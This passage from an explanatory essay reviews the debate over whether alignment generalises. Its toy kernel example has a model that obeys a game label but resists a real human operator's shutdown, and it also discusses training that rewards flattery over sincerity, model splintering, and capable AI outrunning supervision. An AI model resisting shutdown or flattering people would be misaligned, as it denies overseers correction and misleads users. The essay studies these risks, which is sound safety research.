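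Soares says he only skimmed the essay by Pope and Belrose. Pope replied in the comments that he and Belrose had made a different claim from the one Soares attacked. They argued that human values are easy for a model to learn and to connect to its decisions, so a model would become aligned before it became capable enough to destroy civilization.

An invented example shows what this disagreement means for the kernel. Suppose the gradient of a model's score for accepting shutdown has two entries, one for a real human operator and one for a character labelled "operator" in a game. Both features are present in every training example, and the model represents the label twice as strongly, so the gradient is (1, 2). Training raises the score from −2 to +2. The kernel of the input with itself is 1² + 2² = 5, so raising the score by 4 requires a weight of 4/5 on the gradient, which changes the parameters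 by (0.8, 1.6).

| New situation | Gradient if the label is stronger | Final score | Gradient if the human is stronger | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator, no label | (1, 0) | −1.2 | (2, 0) | +1.2 |
| Label, no human operator | (0, 2) | +1.2 | (0, 1) | −1.2 |

In the first case, the model resists a real operator and obeys the label. If it instead represents the human twice as strongly, it does the reverse. Both models behave identically on the training data. Pope in effect claims that human values will be the stronger feature, while Soares sees nothing in training that ensures this.

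Continued training on the same examples doesn't correct the problem, because once the model gives the desired answer, the training signal is close to zero, whatever feature produced that answer. Samin makes the related objection that gradient descent can improve an AI's ability to score well without changing the goal it pursues.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that the wrong feature can fit the training data better than the right one. If raters reward agreeable answers over sincere ones, a sincere model scores worse, and training selects against sincerity. High similarity between situations would then help spread the mistake. According to the essay, this problem will probably grow as developers train models on long tasks with more freedom, because the goals that such training will reward become harder to predict.

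Ordinary tests may not reveal which feature a model uses. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently and generalize differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give an example in language models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents discussing a written specification of the model's intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

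That result supports both sides. As Soares would expect, the fine-tuning data alone did not determine the values. But the developers could influence the outcome by changing what the model learned beforehand, and they substantially reduced harmful behaviour in agents this way.

Developers can also add training examples that separate the two features, such as a human operator without a label. This works when they have anticipated the confusion and can check the right answer. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still check what current models do by reading their outputs, and that the harder task is to make models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check.

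### When further training changes the similarities

A model's features can change as it becomes more capable. *Value generalisation theory of change* uses the term "model splintering" for a change of features that leaves earlier goals without a clear definition. People know what "prevent human suffering" means in typical situations, but nobody can define "human" rigorously for every possible future. A model that once represented all people with one feature might later represent a person and a digital copy of a person separately, and its earlier training would not settle whether the copy should count as human.

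Samin predicts a larger break. He argues that when training gives a model a more general method of solving problems, the new method need not preserve the old goals, because the model can score well with many different goals. His prediction concerns very capable systems, and experiments on current models don't test it directly, though they do suggest that capability training can change representations. Nguyen and colleagues think that prolonged reinforcement learning on hard problems probably moves models far from their original representations.

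Pope expects alignment methods to keep working after most capability improvements. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances, such as better scaling rules and more efficient number formats, and doesn't expect a catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. He also proposes measuring how much each advance weakens each technique.

But these examples mostly concern whether developers can apply a known technique to a new model. They don't show that a model keeps its good behaviour after more training. *Selective Generalization* (2025) reports a consistent trade-off between improving capabilities and maintaining alignment, and finds that mixing alignment data into the training is not enough.

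The optimists' best reply is that developers can repair the damage after each round of training, as OpenAI's researchers mostly did with a misaligned GPT-4o model. Pope and Belrose also argue that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. Samin objects that success with systems less capable than humans is little evidence about more capable ones, whose plans people and weaker models may be unable to evaluate.

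In a 2025 review, Byrnes attributes much of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. Under close supervision, people can correct a model's values as new situations arise. But an AI that makes discoveries on its own creates new options for itself, just as human inventors created contraception. It can still learn whether its ideas work by trying them, but it has no comparable check on its values. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic about this case.

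In his earlier reply, Byrnes also argued that "AI is easy to control" would not apply to AI trained very differently from today's language models. He expects future systems to keep changing their parameters while they work, as human brains do. A kernel or safety test would then describe the system as it was when measured, and developers would have to repeat the measurement as the system learned.
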